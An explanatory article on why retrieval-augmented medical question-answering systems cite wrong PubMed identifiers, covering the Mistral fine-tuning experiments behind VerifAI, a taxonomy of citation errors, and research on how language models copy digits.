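# Hallucinated Citation Identifiers in Retrieval-Augmented Medical Question Answering

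## How medical answers cite retrieved abstracts

A hallucinated citation identifier is a reference number in an AI-generated answer that matches none of the documents the system retrieved for the question. Several medical question-answering systems search PubMed, the biomedical literature database of the United States National Library of Medicine, pass the abstracts they find to a language model, and print an answer with an article number after each claim. The model generates each number a few digits at a time and sometimes gets one or two digits wrong, but the result still looks like an ordinary footnote.

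A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and computes how probable each possible next piece of text, or token, is. A common English word is usually a single token, while a rare word or a long number takes several. The program picks one token, adds it to the end of the text, and repeats the process until the answer is complete. On its own, the program can draw only on patterns learned in training, so its medical statements are hard to check because readers have no particular source document to open.

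Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is the usual remedy. A search step finds documents relevant to the question, and the model writes its answer with those documents in its input. The method is now common in health care. *Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, an August 2026 review by Zhao, Miao and colleagues, covers 157 studies of such systems, 89 of them on clinical question answering. A model can still cite an abstract incorrectly when the right one is in its input, and the review warns that retrieval alone does not make the claims faithful to the documents or the citations correct.

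### One question, from search to citation

In *How do you know that?*, Bašaragin, Ljajić and colleagues (2024) collected 9,075 questions to train and test a system that answers from PubMed abstracts. One of the questions is "Does leisure time physical activity in early pregnancy protect against pre-eclampsia?" (Pre-eclampsia is a dangerous disorder of pregnancy marked by high blood pressure.)

The builders of a question-answering system first need a searchable copy of the literature. The National Library of Medicine releases a complete set of PubMed records once a year, followed by daily files of new, revised and deleted records. Bašaragin and colleagues started with about 36.8 million records and dropped 11.3 million that had no abstract, many of them for articles from before the digital era. They indexed the remaining 25.5 million or so in two ways. The lexical index scores an abstract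 by the words it shares with the question. For the semantic index, a separate model turns each text into a long list of numbers, so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists even when their wording differs.

The search combines the two. Košprdić, Ljajić and colleagues (2026), in *VerifAI*, a later and fuller account of the same system, give the arithmetic. The software divides each score by the highest score of its type for that search, which puts both on a scale from 0 to 1, and then takes a weighted sum:

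hybrid score = 0.7 × lexical score + 0.3 × semantic score

An abstract with a lexical score of 0.8 and a semantic score of 0.5 therefore gets 0.71. Several weightings did about equally well on a set of expert-written questions, and the team chose the one among them that leaned most on meaning. The ten highest-scoring abstracts go forward. (For the questions in the training collection, including the one on pre-eclampsia, the team used a different search that combined free text with named entities. It too delivered ten abstracts per question.)

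The software then pastes the ten retrieved articles, the question and some instructions into a single long text. *Efficient and Reproducible Biomedical Question Answering using Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Stuhlmann, Saxer and Fürst, 2025) includes the template for a similar system, in which each document gets a label such as "doc1", followed by its PubMed number, title, text and relevance score. The article numbers are a tiny part of the text. In the collection that Bašaragin and colleagues built, the question, abstracts and answer together mostly ran to between 4,000 and 6,000 tokens, including the ten short article numbers.

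The model's instructions determine where citations go. Bašaragin and colleagues told the model to put the abstract's identifier in brackets next to each statement, and for models without special training they added an example of the format, "PUBMED:1235". Stuhlmann and colleagues' model returns the answer in one field and a list of all the PubMed numbers it used in another, so readers can see which articles the model used for the whole answer, but not which it used for each sentence.

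The model then writes an answer that cites the retrieved abstracts. For the pre-eclampsia question, Bašaragin and colleagues print an answer from GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model that was among the strongest at the time. According to that answer, women in a Danish cohort who exercised for more than 270 minutes a week in the first trimester had a higher risk of severe pre-eclampsia (PUBMED:19055653), while women around New Haven, Connecticut, who took any regular exercise had a lower risk (PUBMED:15466498). The answer uses six of the ten abstracts, and its conclusion is that the evidence is inconclusive. Five of the six identifiers have eight digits and one has seven, so an identifier with a missing digit would not look odd.

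After the model has produced "severe pre-eclampsia (PUBMED:", the next token has to be a group of digits. The model computes probabilities for all the candidates, as it did for "severe", and selects one. It might produce "190", then "556", then "53". This basic design has no step that looks the number up in a table or copies it mechanically from the input. The software then passes the finished text to the reader.

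### What a PubMed number is

The number is a PMID, or PubMed identifier. The National Library of Medicine describes it as an accession number of one to eight digits with no leading zeros. Every record in PubMed has one, and the library does not reuse a number after deleting its record.

PubMed identifiers (PMIDs) are assigned in sequence, one for each new record, so nobody chooses the digits, according to the University of Zurich's library guide *PMID (PubMed Identifier)*. *XML Help for PubMed Data Providers*, a guide from NCBI, which runs PubMed, describes how records are added. A journal's publisher uploads a file with the title, authors, abstract and other details of each new article. The loading software collects these files five times a day from Monday to Saturday and once on Sunday, then adds the records to PubMed. The publisher then receives the PMIDs.

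A PMID reflects when a record arrived, not what the article is about, so an obstetrics trial and a paper on yeast can have consecutive numbers. PMIDs also have no check digit, so a wrong number looks as valid as the right one. In a book's ISBN, the last digit is computed from the others, which lets software detect most typing errors without consulting a catalogue.

Two other identifiers turn up in medical references, and they are easy to confuse with it. A PMCID belongs to PubMed Central (PMC), the library's free archive of full-text articles. PubMed Central's *PMC FAQs* draw the line this way: a PMID identifies a citation record in PubMed, while a PMCID identifies a full-text article in the archive. An article that is in PubMed but not in the archive has no PMCID. A DOI, or digital object identifier, comes from outside the library altogether. Publishers register DOIs through a registration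 agency, in every field of scholarship, and can send them to PubMed along with the rest of the record. All three can refer to the same article. NCBI uses a 2006 review of blood culture contamination as a sample:

| Identifier | What it identifies | Form | The 2006 review |
|---|---|---|---|
| PMID | The citation record in PubMed | One to eight digits | 17041144 |
| PMCID | The full text in PubMed Central | "PMC" and a number | PMC1592696 |
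| DOI | The publication itself, wherever it is hosted | "10.", a registrant's code, a slash and a suffix | 10.1128/CMR.00062-05 |

The letters "CMR" in this DOI are the initials of the journal, *Clinical Microbiology Reviews*, and hint at where the article was published, but the PMID contains no such hint. The digits of the PMCID are also unrelated to those of the PMID, so dropping the "PMC" from PMC1592696 leaves a number that looks like a PMID but does not belong to this review. A program has to use a lookup service, such as the converter in NCBI's *Cross-reference article identifiers*, to get from one identifier to another.

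### What the number does for a clinician

The answer on pre-eclampsia paraphrases a finding and attaches a number, but gives no authors, titles or journals. A doctor who wants to know how the Danish researchers measured exercise, or how many women developed severe disease, has to look up that number. This is easy when the number is correct, because PubMed's ordinary search box accepts a PMID on its own, according to *What is PMID?*, a help page from the library of California State University, Long Beach. The record opens with its abstract. Košprdić and colleagues treat correct PMIDs as essential because they connect the answer to the original abstracts and let users verify it.

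A single wrong digit in an identifier breaks the link between a claim and its source. The number may open no record, in which case a doctor who looks it up knows that something is wrong but not which article was meant. It may also open an unrelated paper. A doctor who clicks through will probably notice that a study of dental implants has no bearing on exercise in pregnancy, but one who doesn't may trust the claim more than if it had no reference.

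Without a correct identifier, a doctor may eventually find the original article by searching for a detail in the answer, such as "a cohort in Denmark". But that means repeating the literature search that the system was supposed to save. Many generated sentences contain no such detail, so in practice the identifier is the only way to trace a claim to its evidence.

### Five ways for a citation to fail

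A wrong digit in an identifier is only one of the errors that can occur when an answer cites an abstract, and the others need different remedies. An example with an invented drug, trials and numbers helps to distinguish these errors. Suppose a doctor asks whether a drug called cardolan prevents migraine, and the retrieved set includes two trials. In article 31482067, researchers gave the drug to 200 adults, whose migraine days fell from eight a month to five. In article 29775310, other researchers gave it to 90 adolescents, found no benefit, and recorded dizziness in ten of them. A correct answer might include the sentence "Cardolan reduced migraine days in adults from eight a month to five (31482067)."

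Suppose the same sentence instead cites PMID 31482061. No retrieved article has that number, so it is a hallucinated identifier, whether or not it belongs to another PubMed record. It differs from a retrieved PMID by only one digit, so it is also a *near-miss identifier*, a term that covers differences of one or two digits. The sentence is still true, and the article that supports it exists and was in the model's input.

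If the sentence about adults ends in 29775310 instead, the model has printed a *swapped identifier*, which is the PMID of a retrieved article other than the one the claim came from. It is not a hallucinated identifier, because the number was in the input. A doctor who opens it finds a trial of the same drug for the same disease, but in different patients and with the opposite result. This error is harder to recognise than a citation that leads to a paper on dental implants, and the doctor may conclude that the answer misreported the trial.

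A misattribution is any citation whose identifier is real but belongs to a different article from the one described or used. A swapped identifier is one example, and so is a near-miss identifier if the altered number belongs to another article.

A *fabricated reference* cites an article that does not exist. For example, an answer might cite "Hartwell and Lindqvist, *Cardolan for migraine in older adults*, 2021" when no such people published such a study. Correcting the digits cannot repair this, whereas a near-miss identifier is a wrong number for a real article, which can be found once the digits are corrected. When an answer gives only a PMID and it leads to no article, that may be enough to establish that the identifier is hallucinated, but not that the model invented a study.

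The remaining faults are in the sentence itself, and the cited number can be correct. In "Cardolan reduced migraine days in adults from eight a month to five but made one adult in nine dizzy (31482067)," the benefit comes from the trial in adults and the dizziness from the trial in adolescents. This is a *blended claim*, a statement that joins details from several sources into something that no single cited source contains. It sounds well informed because each half comes from a retrieved abstract. An answer can combine the same two trials without this fault by keeping each finding with its own patients and citing both, as in "Cardolan helped adults (31482067) but not adolescents (29775310)."

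The last fault is *a correct identifier on an unsupported claim*. A source supports a claim when its text is enough to establish the claim. If the answer reads "Cardolan prevents migraine in pregnant women (31482067)", the citation leads to the article the model was using, but the researchers did not study pregnant women. Košprdić and colleagues label each pair of claim and source as "support", "contradict" or "no evidence". The sentence about pregnant women would be labelled "no evidence", and a sentence saying the drug increased the number of migraine days would be labelled "contradict". Both labels count as unsupported. Košprdić and colleagues count details such as dates, doses and names as claims, as well as broad conclusions, so an answer can get a trial's main result right and still make an unsupported claim about the dose.

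A blended claim with a single citation is also, strictly, unsupported by that citation. But the dizziness came from another retrieved abstract, whereas no retrieved abstract mentioned the pregnant women in the other example. The faults can also occur together. If the sentence about dizzy adults ended in 31482061, a reader could correct the last digit and open the right trial, but the statement about adults would still be false.

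## Identifiers wrong by one or two digits: the Mistral experiments

Bašaragin and colleagues described identifiers wrong by one or two digits in July 2024, in the same paper that contains the pre-eclampsia answer. The team, from the Institute for Artificial Intelligence of Serbia and the drug company Bayer, wanted a system that a company could run entirely on its own machines, since firms with confidential research data are wary of sending it to an outside provider such as OpenAI. That ruled out GPT-4 Turbo for routine question answering, so the team used it to write thousands of sample answers and trained a much smaller model to imitate them. All of these models are now several generations old, so their error rates are not estimates for the systems of 2026.

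### Teaching a small model to cite

The small model was Mistral-7B, which anyone can download from the French company Mistral AI. It has about seven billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. The team tested both versions of its instruction-following edition that existed at the time, v0.1 and v0.2. The first can process about 8,000 tokens of text at once, and the second about 32,000. The longest example in the team's data was 6,987 tokens, including the question, abstracts and answer, so all ten abstracts fit within v0.1's limit.

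The training set, PQAref, contains 9,075 questions randomly selected from PubMedQA, an older set of research questions, many of which are titles of PubMed articles. Each question comes with its ten abstracts and an answer by GPT-4 Turbo, which was instructed to stay within 300 words but did not do so reliably. The answers range from 69 to 1,221 tokens after software deleted any unfinished last sentence. For 25 questions, the abstracts contained no direct answer, and those replies cite nothing.

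The team set aside a tenth of the collection, 908 questions, for the final test and another tenth for monitoring the training. They used the rest for fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on examples of the desired behaviour. Their method, QLoRA, reduces the computing resources needed by freezing the original parameters in a compressed form and training a small number of new ones, here about 27 million, or less than half a percent of the total. Both versions went through the examples twice with the same settings, and the training took about 32 hours on a single graphics processor.

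This left four models to compare, the untuned and tuned versions of v0.1 and v0.2. The prompt for the untuned models included the instruction to cite and the sample format. The prompt for the tuned models only asked them to use the abstracts, so any citing they did came from the training examples.

### Counts and rates

The team then checked whether each identifier in the answers, including GPT-4 Turbo's, was among the ten PMIDs in the model's input for that question. They found 119 hallucinated identifiers across all five models, two thirds of them from tuned v0.1.

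| Model | References | Hallucinated identifiers | Rate per reference | Chance of at least one in four references | Answers with no reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 3,464 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 2 (0.2%) |
| Mistral v0.1, untuned | 2,285 | 11 | 0.48% | 1.9% | 527 (58.0%) |
| Mistral v0.1, tuned | 3,648 | 79 | 2.17% | 8.4% | 8 (0.9%) |
| Mistral v0.2, untuned | 4,307 | 26 | 0.60% | 2.4% | 165 (18.2%) |
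| Mistral v0.2, tuned | 3,816 | 3 | 0.08% | 0.3% | 5 (0.6%) |

The rate per reference is the number of hallucinated identifiers divided by the number of references. A reader, however, sees a whole answer at a time, and the tuned models averaged about four references per answer. If each reference has the same probability *p* of being wrong, and the errors are independent of one another, the chance that an answer with *n* references contains at least one wrong identifier is

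1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

For tuned v0.1, *p* is 79/3,648, or 0.0217, so the formula gives a probability of 0.084 that an answer with four references contains at least one wrong identifier. That is about one answer in twelve, compared with about one in 320 for tuned v0.2. A service that gave a thousand such answers a day would print around 87 wrong identifiers with tuned v0.1 and three with tuned v0.2.

The errors may not be independent, since a model that gets one identifier wrong may be more likely to get another wrong in the same answer. The 79 errors would then be in fewer answers. The paper is ambiguous about this, because Bašaragin and colleagues report 79 hallucinated IDs in their results but 79 hallucinated answers in their conclusion. If every wrong identifier was in a different answer, 8.7% of the 908 answers contained one, which is close to the calculated figure. The share was lower if some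 answers contained several.

The paper also does not specify whether its reference totals include the wrong identifiers, but this uncertainty matters less. Adding another 79 references to tuned v0.1's total would lower its rate only from 2.17% to 2.12%.

Raw error counts are a poor guide to which model copies identifiers best. Untuned v0.1 had the second-fewest errors among the Mistral models, with 11 against 26 for untuned v0.2, but it cited nothing in 527 of its 908 answers and so had fewer chances to miscopy an identifier. Most of those 527 answers did address the question. For example, when asked about exercise and pre-eclampsia, it gave an unqualified "No" without citing any of the abstracts in its input, which disagreed with each other. Per reference, the two untuned versions had error rates of 0.48% and 0.60%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

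The tuned models together gave only 13 answers without references. The team found that these answers stated that none of the abstracts was relevant, which is the right output when the search has found nothing useful. Any report of identifier errors should therefore also give the total number of references and the number of answers that should have had references but didn't.

### Opposite effects of the same training

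After fine-tuning, the rate of hallucinated identifiers rose about four and a half times in v0.1 and fell to roughly an eighth in v0.2, even though both versions trained on the same examples with the same settings. Faulty examples are an unlikely cause, since the team found no hallucinated identifiers in GPT-4 Turbo's answers. The difference between the tuned versions is also too large to attribute to chance. If the errors are treated as independent, the 95% confidence intervals are about 1.7% to 2.7% for tuned v0.1 and about 0.02% to 0.23% for tuned v0.2.

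Tuned v0.1 was good at citing relevant abstracts. For 823 of the test questions, the input included an abstract whose title matched the question, which the team treated as the most relevant. Untuned v0.1 failed to cite this abstract in 60.4% of cases, tuned v0.1 in 3.5%, and tuned v0.2 in 1.2%. The team also judged all 100 abstracts for ten random questions by hand and found 42 of them relevant. Tuned v0.1 cited 76% of those, more than any other model, while tuned v0.2 cited 67% and GPT-4 Turbo 62%. Ten questions is a very small sample, but tuned v0.1 also came first when the team repeated the exercise with abstracts from its own search system.

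In this small sample, tuned v0.1 was the best model at finding relevant articles and the worst at copying their identifiers. Training improved its choice of articles but made its copying less accurate. An evaluator who measured only how many relevant abstracts each model cited would have chosen tuned v0.1, and users would have received the highest rate of broken references.

Nearly all that is known about the form of these errors comes from one sentence in the paper, which says that the hallucinated IDs differ from the actual ones by one or two digits. Lorenzo Cassano, a co-author who reported the same experiment in a master's thesis at the University of Bologna, *VerifAI: Towards an Open-Source Scientific Generative Question-Answering System* (2024), is slightly more cautious and writes that they "typically" did. Even the weaker claim is informative, because if a model made up plausible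 eight-digit PMIDs without regard to its input, fewer than one in a thousand would fall within two digits of any of the ten retrieved PMIDs. IDs that are consistently this close must have been miscopied from the input.

Bašaragin and colleagues also read some of the answers to check whether the text was wrong when the identifier was. They concluded that tuned v0.1 also tended to mix information from several abstracts, while tuned v0.2 took its content from the right abstract and got only some of the identifier's digits wrong.

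If that reading is correct, restoring the digits would repair a citation from tuned v0.2, but not necessarily one from tuned v0.1.

The team reports that this behaviour stayed the same at different temperatures. Temperature controls how often a model picks a token other than the most probable one, and lowering it is a common first response to erratic output. The paper gives neither the temperatures tested nor the error count at each, so this finding is less well supported than the counts in the table, but it suggests that random sampling was not the main source of the wrong digits.

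### How far the numbers carry

Mistral's seven billion parameters made it a small model even in 2024, and GPT-4 Turbo, the largest model in the comparison, made no errors in 3,464 references. That doesn't mean its error rate was zero. A model with the same error rate as tuned v0.2 would have about a one in fifteen chance of making no errors in that many references. GPT-4 Turbo's answers had also been edited to remove unfinished sentences. The test shows that GPT-4 Turbo rarely if ever miscopied a PMID from ten abstracts, but it doesn't establish that GPT-4 Turbo was more accurate than tuned v0.2, the small model trained on its output.

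The team ran the tuned models, but not the untuned ones, with a mild repetition penalty, which makes a token less likely if it has already occurred in the text. Citing a PMID means repeating digits from the input, so the penalty may have caused some of the errors, a possibility the paper does not discuss. The penalty can't account for the gap between the two tuned versions, because both had it. But some of the rise in v0.1 from 0.48% to 2.17% could be due to the penalty rather than the training.

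The paper reports one tuned model per version, one collection of examples and one teacher. Training the same model twice can give somewhat different results, so without repeat runs we can't tell how much of the contrast comes from the versions and how much from variation between runs. On this evidence, fine-tuning can cure or cause near misses, but we can't conclude that it does either in general.

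The manual inspection is the weakest part of the evidence. Bašaragin and colleagues do not report how many answers they inspected for blending or how many showed it. They also don't list the wrong identifiers beside the right ones, so readers can't tell whether the errors fall mostly in the last digits, whether digits change or disappear, or how many of the wrong numbers belong to real articles. Those details would matter for designing a repair tool. For example, a program that looks for the closest retrieved PMID works well only if one candidate is clearly closer than the others.

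The count also leaves out swapped identifiers, since those numbers were in the input. The 0.08% for tuned v0.2 therefore covers only numbers from outside the input, and the rate of wrong citations may be higher. The test questions were also unusually convenient, because in nine out of ten cases the input contained an article with the question as its title. A doctor typing a question in everyday words may not get such a match.

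### What followed

Košprdić and colleagues chose tuned v0.2 for VerifAI, the finished system they described in 2026. They explained that it produced far fewer hallucinated PMIDs than tuned v0.1, cited the most relevant abstract slightly more often and usually gave more information. They judged that v0.1's better results on the ten hand-checked questions did not outweigh its citation problems. They kept PMIDs as the model's citation labels, although the team had proposed trying the numerals 1 to 10 in 2024.

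The results table in the 2026 paper repeats the counts for v0.2, with rates of 0.60% before tuning and 0.08% after, but has no column for tuned v0.1. The omission matters because the paper presents the tuning as a way for small models to cite about as faithfully as the largest ones, and that claim fits only one of the two models the team tuned. After the same tuning, one in twelve of v0.1's answers had a broken reference, but the paper reports only that v0.1 did worse.

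The 2026 paper adds a test of the complete system on 178 questions from BioASQ, an annual competition in biomedical question answering, but no new count of identifiers. GPT-4 Turbo graded the answers against ones written by experts, under instructions to ignore the PMIDs. This is sensible for grading medical content, since the expert answers had no PMIDs to compare, but it also means that a wrong digit in a PMID could not lower the score.

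Competitions are an obvious place to look for newer figures because many teams answer the same questions under the same rules. BioASQ is not well suited to this, however, because systems in its main question-answering task submit relevant PubMed documents and snippets in one phase and write their answers in another (*Overview of BioASQ 2025* (2025)).

The document list and the prose are separate outputs there, so the format doesn't directly show how many identifiers were miscopied next to a claim.

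The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a long-running series of shared tests for search technology, comes closer. Its biomedical track, BioGen, requires answers with up to three PMIDs for each sentence. *Overview of TREC 2024 Biomedical Generative Retrieval (BioGen) Track*, by Gupta, Demner-Fushman and colleagues, reports on 30 sets of answers from five teams. Human assessors labelled each cited article as supporting the sentence, contradicting it, neutral or not relevant. In the best set of answers by this measure, about 80% of the citations were supportive. The other 20% could include near misses, but the labels don't distinguish a miscopied number from a badly chosen article. An assessor who found a paper on dental implants cited for a sentence about pregnancy would presumably mark it "not relevant" in either case.

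*Overview of TREC 2025 Biomedical Generative Retrieval (BioGen) Track*, by Gupta, Demner-Fushman and colleagues, reports that the following year's event was much larger, with 87 sets of entries from 15 teams. The organisers allowed only PMIDs from a collection of 26.8 million abstracts that they had released. This condition is much looser than a membership check, because an identifier wrong by one or two digits still satisfies it if the altered number belongs to another abstract in the collection. The published scores again concern support and contradiction. In the answers that experts assessed, the share of supportive citations ranged from about 23% to 92%, and an identifier error rate of 2% would not be visible among differences that large.

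Some BioGen entries could not have revealed much about how well models copy PMIDs. The organisers' baseline prompt asks for citations in the form [1][2][3]. *Negation is Not Semantic* (Sahoo, Sasidharan and colleagues, 2026) describes a GE HealthCare entry in which GPT-4o also cites by numeral. An automatic grader found at least one supportive citation for 98.77% of the entry's sentences, but GPT-4o did not have to write an eight-digit PMID for any of them.

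## Why a model can miscopy a number in front of it

When tuned v0.1 printed a PMID with a wrong digit, the correct PMID was usually in its input, a few thousand tokens earlier. The model predicts the number token by token instead of copying it mechanically, so one wrong token makes the PMID wrong.

### From digits to tokens

Before a model processes text, a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, and tokenizers treat digits differently. Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) accounted for this in *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* when testing how well models copy strings of two symbols. For OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, they built some of the strings from "000" and "111", because each is a single token for these models. For Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Plus, they used single digits. The PMID 38412907 would thus be three tokens for GPT-5.5 (384,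 129 and 07) and eight for Gemini. Mistral-7B's tokenizer also splits numbers into single digits.

When each token holds a single digit, one wrong token changes one digit, but when tokens hold groups of three, one wrong token can change up to three. The near misses in the Mistral experiments therefore come from one or two wrong tokens out of eight. If each wrong PMID from tuned v0.1 had a single wrong digit, the model got about one digit in 370 wrong.

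Spelling, grammar and meaning all help a model complete "pre-eclamp" correctly, but the first seven digits of a PMID don't help it predict the eighth. Haque, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation*, compare copying numbers to copying random bits. They also cite evidence that some models represent numbers digit by digit internally, which would explain why a miscopied number tends to have a wrong digit somewhere rather than being slightly too high or too low.

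### Copying by context and by position

A model computes the next token using attention, which gives each earlier token a weight and draws information from the tokens in proportion to their weights. A model has many attention heads, each of which sets the weights differently. Some of them, known as induction heads, make copying possible. An induction head finds an earlier place in the text where the last few tokens also occurred and raises the score of whatever came next there. If the answer so far ends in "3841" and the input contains "38412907", the head raises the score of "2".

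Wen and colleagues call this context-based copying. The alternative is position-based copying, in which the model tracks its position in the copy and retrieves the token at the same position in the original, so the fifth digit of the copy comes from the fifth digit of the source. A model that copies this way can't confuse two similar passages, but the method is harder to learn because the distance between a token and its copy varies. In the team's test strings, the distance depends on string length. In a medical answer, it also depends on which abstract the model is citing and how much of the answer it has already written.

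The team proved that a model with only one layer and the usual ways of encoding position cannot copy every string of zeros and ones, even if the strings have at most five symbols. Two layers are enough in principle. Large models have dozens of layers, so they could copy by position, but training may or may not lead them to do so.

A model seems to copy a string partly by tracking position and partly by matching local context. Wen and colleagues trained a small model on strings of up to 100 symbols and examined its attention weights on a string it had miscopied. Some of the attention went to the markers before and after the original string, from which the model could compute its position, and some followed local matches. In the final layer, the attention fell on the correct symbol but also, at regular intervals, on wrong ones nearby. Wen and colleagues conjecture that large models copy by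 a similar mixture.

In a further experiment, the team trained pairs of language models that differed only in how they encode position. One model in each pair used the standard method, and the other arranged the text in rows and columns so that a symbol and its copy ended up in the same column. After extra training on strings of up to about 1,000 symbols, both models in the largest pair, with 1.4 billion parameters each, copied nearly every string of that length. At 2,000 symbols, the standard model copied 26.8% of the strings correctly and the other copied all of them. The way a model encodes position can evidently make a large difference to copying, which matters for the Mistral results because v0.1 and v0.2 handle position differently.

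### Two PMIDs that begin alike

Suppose the retrieved set for a question about cardolan, the invented migraine drug, includes a trial with the PMID 38412907 and a safety study with the PMID 38415520. The model has just written a sentence about the trial and opened a bracket. All ten retrieved PMIDs are possible continuations, since each follows the same kind of label in the input. The model has to choose by matching the meaning of its sentence to the trial's abstract. It writes the digits 3, 8, 4 and 1, which begin both PMIDs.

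Both PMIDs contain "3841", followed by a 2 in one and a 5 in the other. An induction head looking for those four digits therefore matches both places. The link to the trial should make the 2 more likely, but if that link is too weak, the model writes a 5, and the answer now reads "38415".

If the model copies by context, "38415" matches only the safety study's PMID, so it continues with 5, 2 and 0 and produces 38415520, a swapped identifier. If it copies by position, it continues with the sixth, seventh and eighth digits of the trial's PMID, which are 9, 0 and 7, and produces 38415907, a near miss with one wrong digit.

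The same error produces a different result in a model that groups digits in threes. After "384", the model has to choose between 129 and 155. If it picks 155 and then copies the last two digits from the trial's PMID, it outputs 38415507, which differs from both the trial's PMID and the safety study's in two digits.

On this account, a near miss requires some of each method, because relying on position alone would get the number right and relying on context alone would copy the wrong number to its end. The account also implies that a model prone to near misses will produce some swapped identifiers, which Bašaragin and colleagues did not count. But the example only applies the theory to PMIDs, which Wen and colleagues did not test. The Mistral paper does not list the wrong numbers, so readers can't check whether the wrong digits came from another article in the set.

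### How well current models copy

In June 2026, Wen and colleagues tested the five large models on highly repetitive text. They made some strings by a rule that doubles the string at each step, and others by drawing 95% a's and 5% b's at random. They used 50 strings in each of five length bands, ranging from 128 to 4,095 symbols. In a task closer to everyday work, the models had to turn lists of 200 to 500 measurements, which repeated every two to ten values, into Python code. All five models failed on a substantial share of the inputs. Accuracy fell as the inputs got longer, often to well below 50%.

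Longer strings also contain more repetition, so the team ran another test with strings fixed at 1,000 symbols. They repeated a block of four to ten symbols until the string was full, then flipped 2% to 30% of the symbols at random. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.6-Plus all copied less accurately when more of the repeated blocks were intact, as one would expect if the models were partly relying on local matches.

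*Copying Under Repetition* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared how well GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.5 copy random and repetitive text. The strings were 30, 100, 300, 1,000 or 3,000 lowercase letters long, with 50 trials for each length and type of string. The models copied random letters almost flawlessly but did much worse on strings made of long runs of the same letter, or of one letter throughout. Qwen3.5 returned 79,984 characters when asked to copy 300 b's. It also gave 112 empty answers to repetitive strings and none to random ones.

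Random text is easy to copy because a short stretch of it is nearly always unique. In 3,000 random letters, any given run of five has only about a one in 4,000 chance of appearing again, so an attention head that matches on the last five letters will almost always find the right place. Older models could also copy random text. In *Limitations of Language Models in Arithmetic and Symbolic Induction*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2022) gave OpenAI's GPT-3 random numbers of up to 80 digits, with spaces between the digits, and it copied nearly all of them correctly. However, it could not reliably copy more than 30 repetitions of a single digit.

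Qian and colleagues also trained a smaller model, T5, to copy numbers. Its few errors on seven-digit numbers show another way a model can lose its place. T5 wrote 6 0 6 5 where the original had 6 0 6 0 6 5, apparently because it matched on "6" or "0 6" and skipped ahead. The same error in a PMID would remove two digits.

### Ten short numbers in a long input

Ten PMIDs are much more like random letters than like a string of b's, but they are slightly riskier to copy because there are only ten digits, so short matches are more common than among letters. If the digits were random, a model matching on the last three digits it had written would find a false match in one of the other nine PMIDs about once in 22 attempts. With four digits, the rate would fall to about one in 280, and with five, to about one in 3,700. But the model can match on five digits only after it has written most of the PMID.

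The opening digits are also less random than the rest. PMIDs run in sequence, so articles added around the same time begin with the same digits. Two of the articles that GPT-4 Turbo cited on exercise and pre-eclampsia have the PMIDs 19055653 and 19916877, which diverge at the third digit and so are unlikely to be confused. But a search for recent trials of a new drug could easily return several that share their first three digits.

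The length of the list should not be a problem, because ten PMIDs are far below the limits found in two studies of copying. Haque and colleagues had 11 downloadable models copy lists of decimal numbers, each with eight digits before the decimal point and 20 after it, into Python code. With 100 numbers, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b made no errors in any of its runs. With 300, none of the 11 models produced a perfect copy in 2,200 attempts. The two models in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) copied a sequence exactly up to 420 and 448 items, then began to drop or duplicate whole stretches.

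These tests suggest that a leading model of 2026 should almost never miscopy a PMID from ten abstracts, and that its rare errors should occur mostly when several of the retrieved PMIDs share digits. GPT-4 Turbo made no copying errors in the Mistral experiments, which fits this. But most of the tests involve only copying, whereas a medical system has to choose among ten PMIDs while summarising the studies.

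Extra work of this kind can disrupt copying. In *Degradation of Language Models under Controlled Load*, Kutomanov (2026) had seven models reproduce a text of random words while replacing certain words according to rules. Kutomanov counted losing one's place separately from making wrong replacements. In every model, the odds of losing the place were at least a hundred times higher when the rules applied to every word than when they applied to very few. Those texts were far longer than a PMID, so the effect on copying a PMID will not be the same size, though it may be in the same direction.

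Small models are also less dependable than the leading ones. In *When Copying Is Hard*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked three models with four to eight billion parameters, close to Mistral-7B's size, to copy long random strings resembling security keys. Before any extra training, the models copied between 43% and 67% of the keys exactly. In one failed copy, the model changed "IPv" to "Ipv" but got all the characters around it right, the same kind of error as a near-miss PMID.

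Zhang and colleagues also measured how far the correct token's score was above the highest-scoring alternative at each step. The gap was usually large, and the errors clustered where it was close to zero, typically with the correct token scoring second by a small margin. The team added a small program that adjusts the scores when they are this close, without changing the model itself. With it, one of the models, Mistral AI's Ministral-8B, copied every key exactly, up from 42.8%. The model had evidently found the right place in its input, and its only failure was not scoring the correct token clearly above the alternatives.

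Near-ties would also explain why Bašaragin and colleagues saw the same behaviour at different temperatures. At temperature 0, a model always prints the highest-scoring token, even when that token is a wrong digit only slightly ahead of the right one. Zhang and colleagues ran all their tests at this setting and still saw errors. At a higher temperature, the model sometimes prints the right digit when a wrong one is slightly ahead, but it also sometimes prints a wrong digit when the right one is slightly ahead.

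### The sliding window

None of this explains why the same fine-tuning made copying worse in Mistral v0.1 and better in v0.2. Bašaragin and colleagues did not test any causes, so the explanations here are inferences. Others can test them using the questions and fine-tuning results that the team published.

One difference between the versions is that v0.1 has a sliding attention window and v0.2 does not. Mistral AI's published configuration for v0.1 sets the window at 4,096 tokens, so in each layer a token can draw directly on only the 4,096 most recent tokens. Information from further back can still reach the answer, but only in stages, with a token in the middle of the input picking it up in one layer and a later token picking it up from there in the next.

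Most of the team's examples had between 4,000 and 6,000 tokens, including the answer. In an example with 5,000 tokens, roughly the first 900 are outside the window by the time the model writes its last citation. If the abstracts are about equally long, these 900 tokens include the PMIDs of the first two. In an example with 6,000 tokens, about four PMIDs are outside the window. The model can use this earlier text only indirectly, through information passed along in stages, and the gist of an abstract may survive that better than eight arbitrary digits do.

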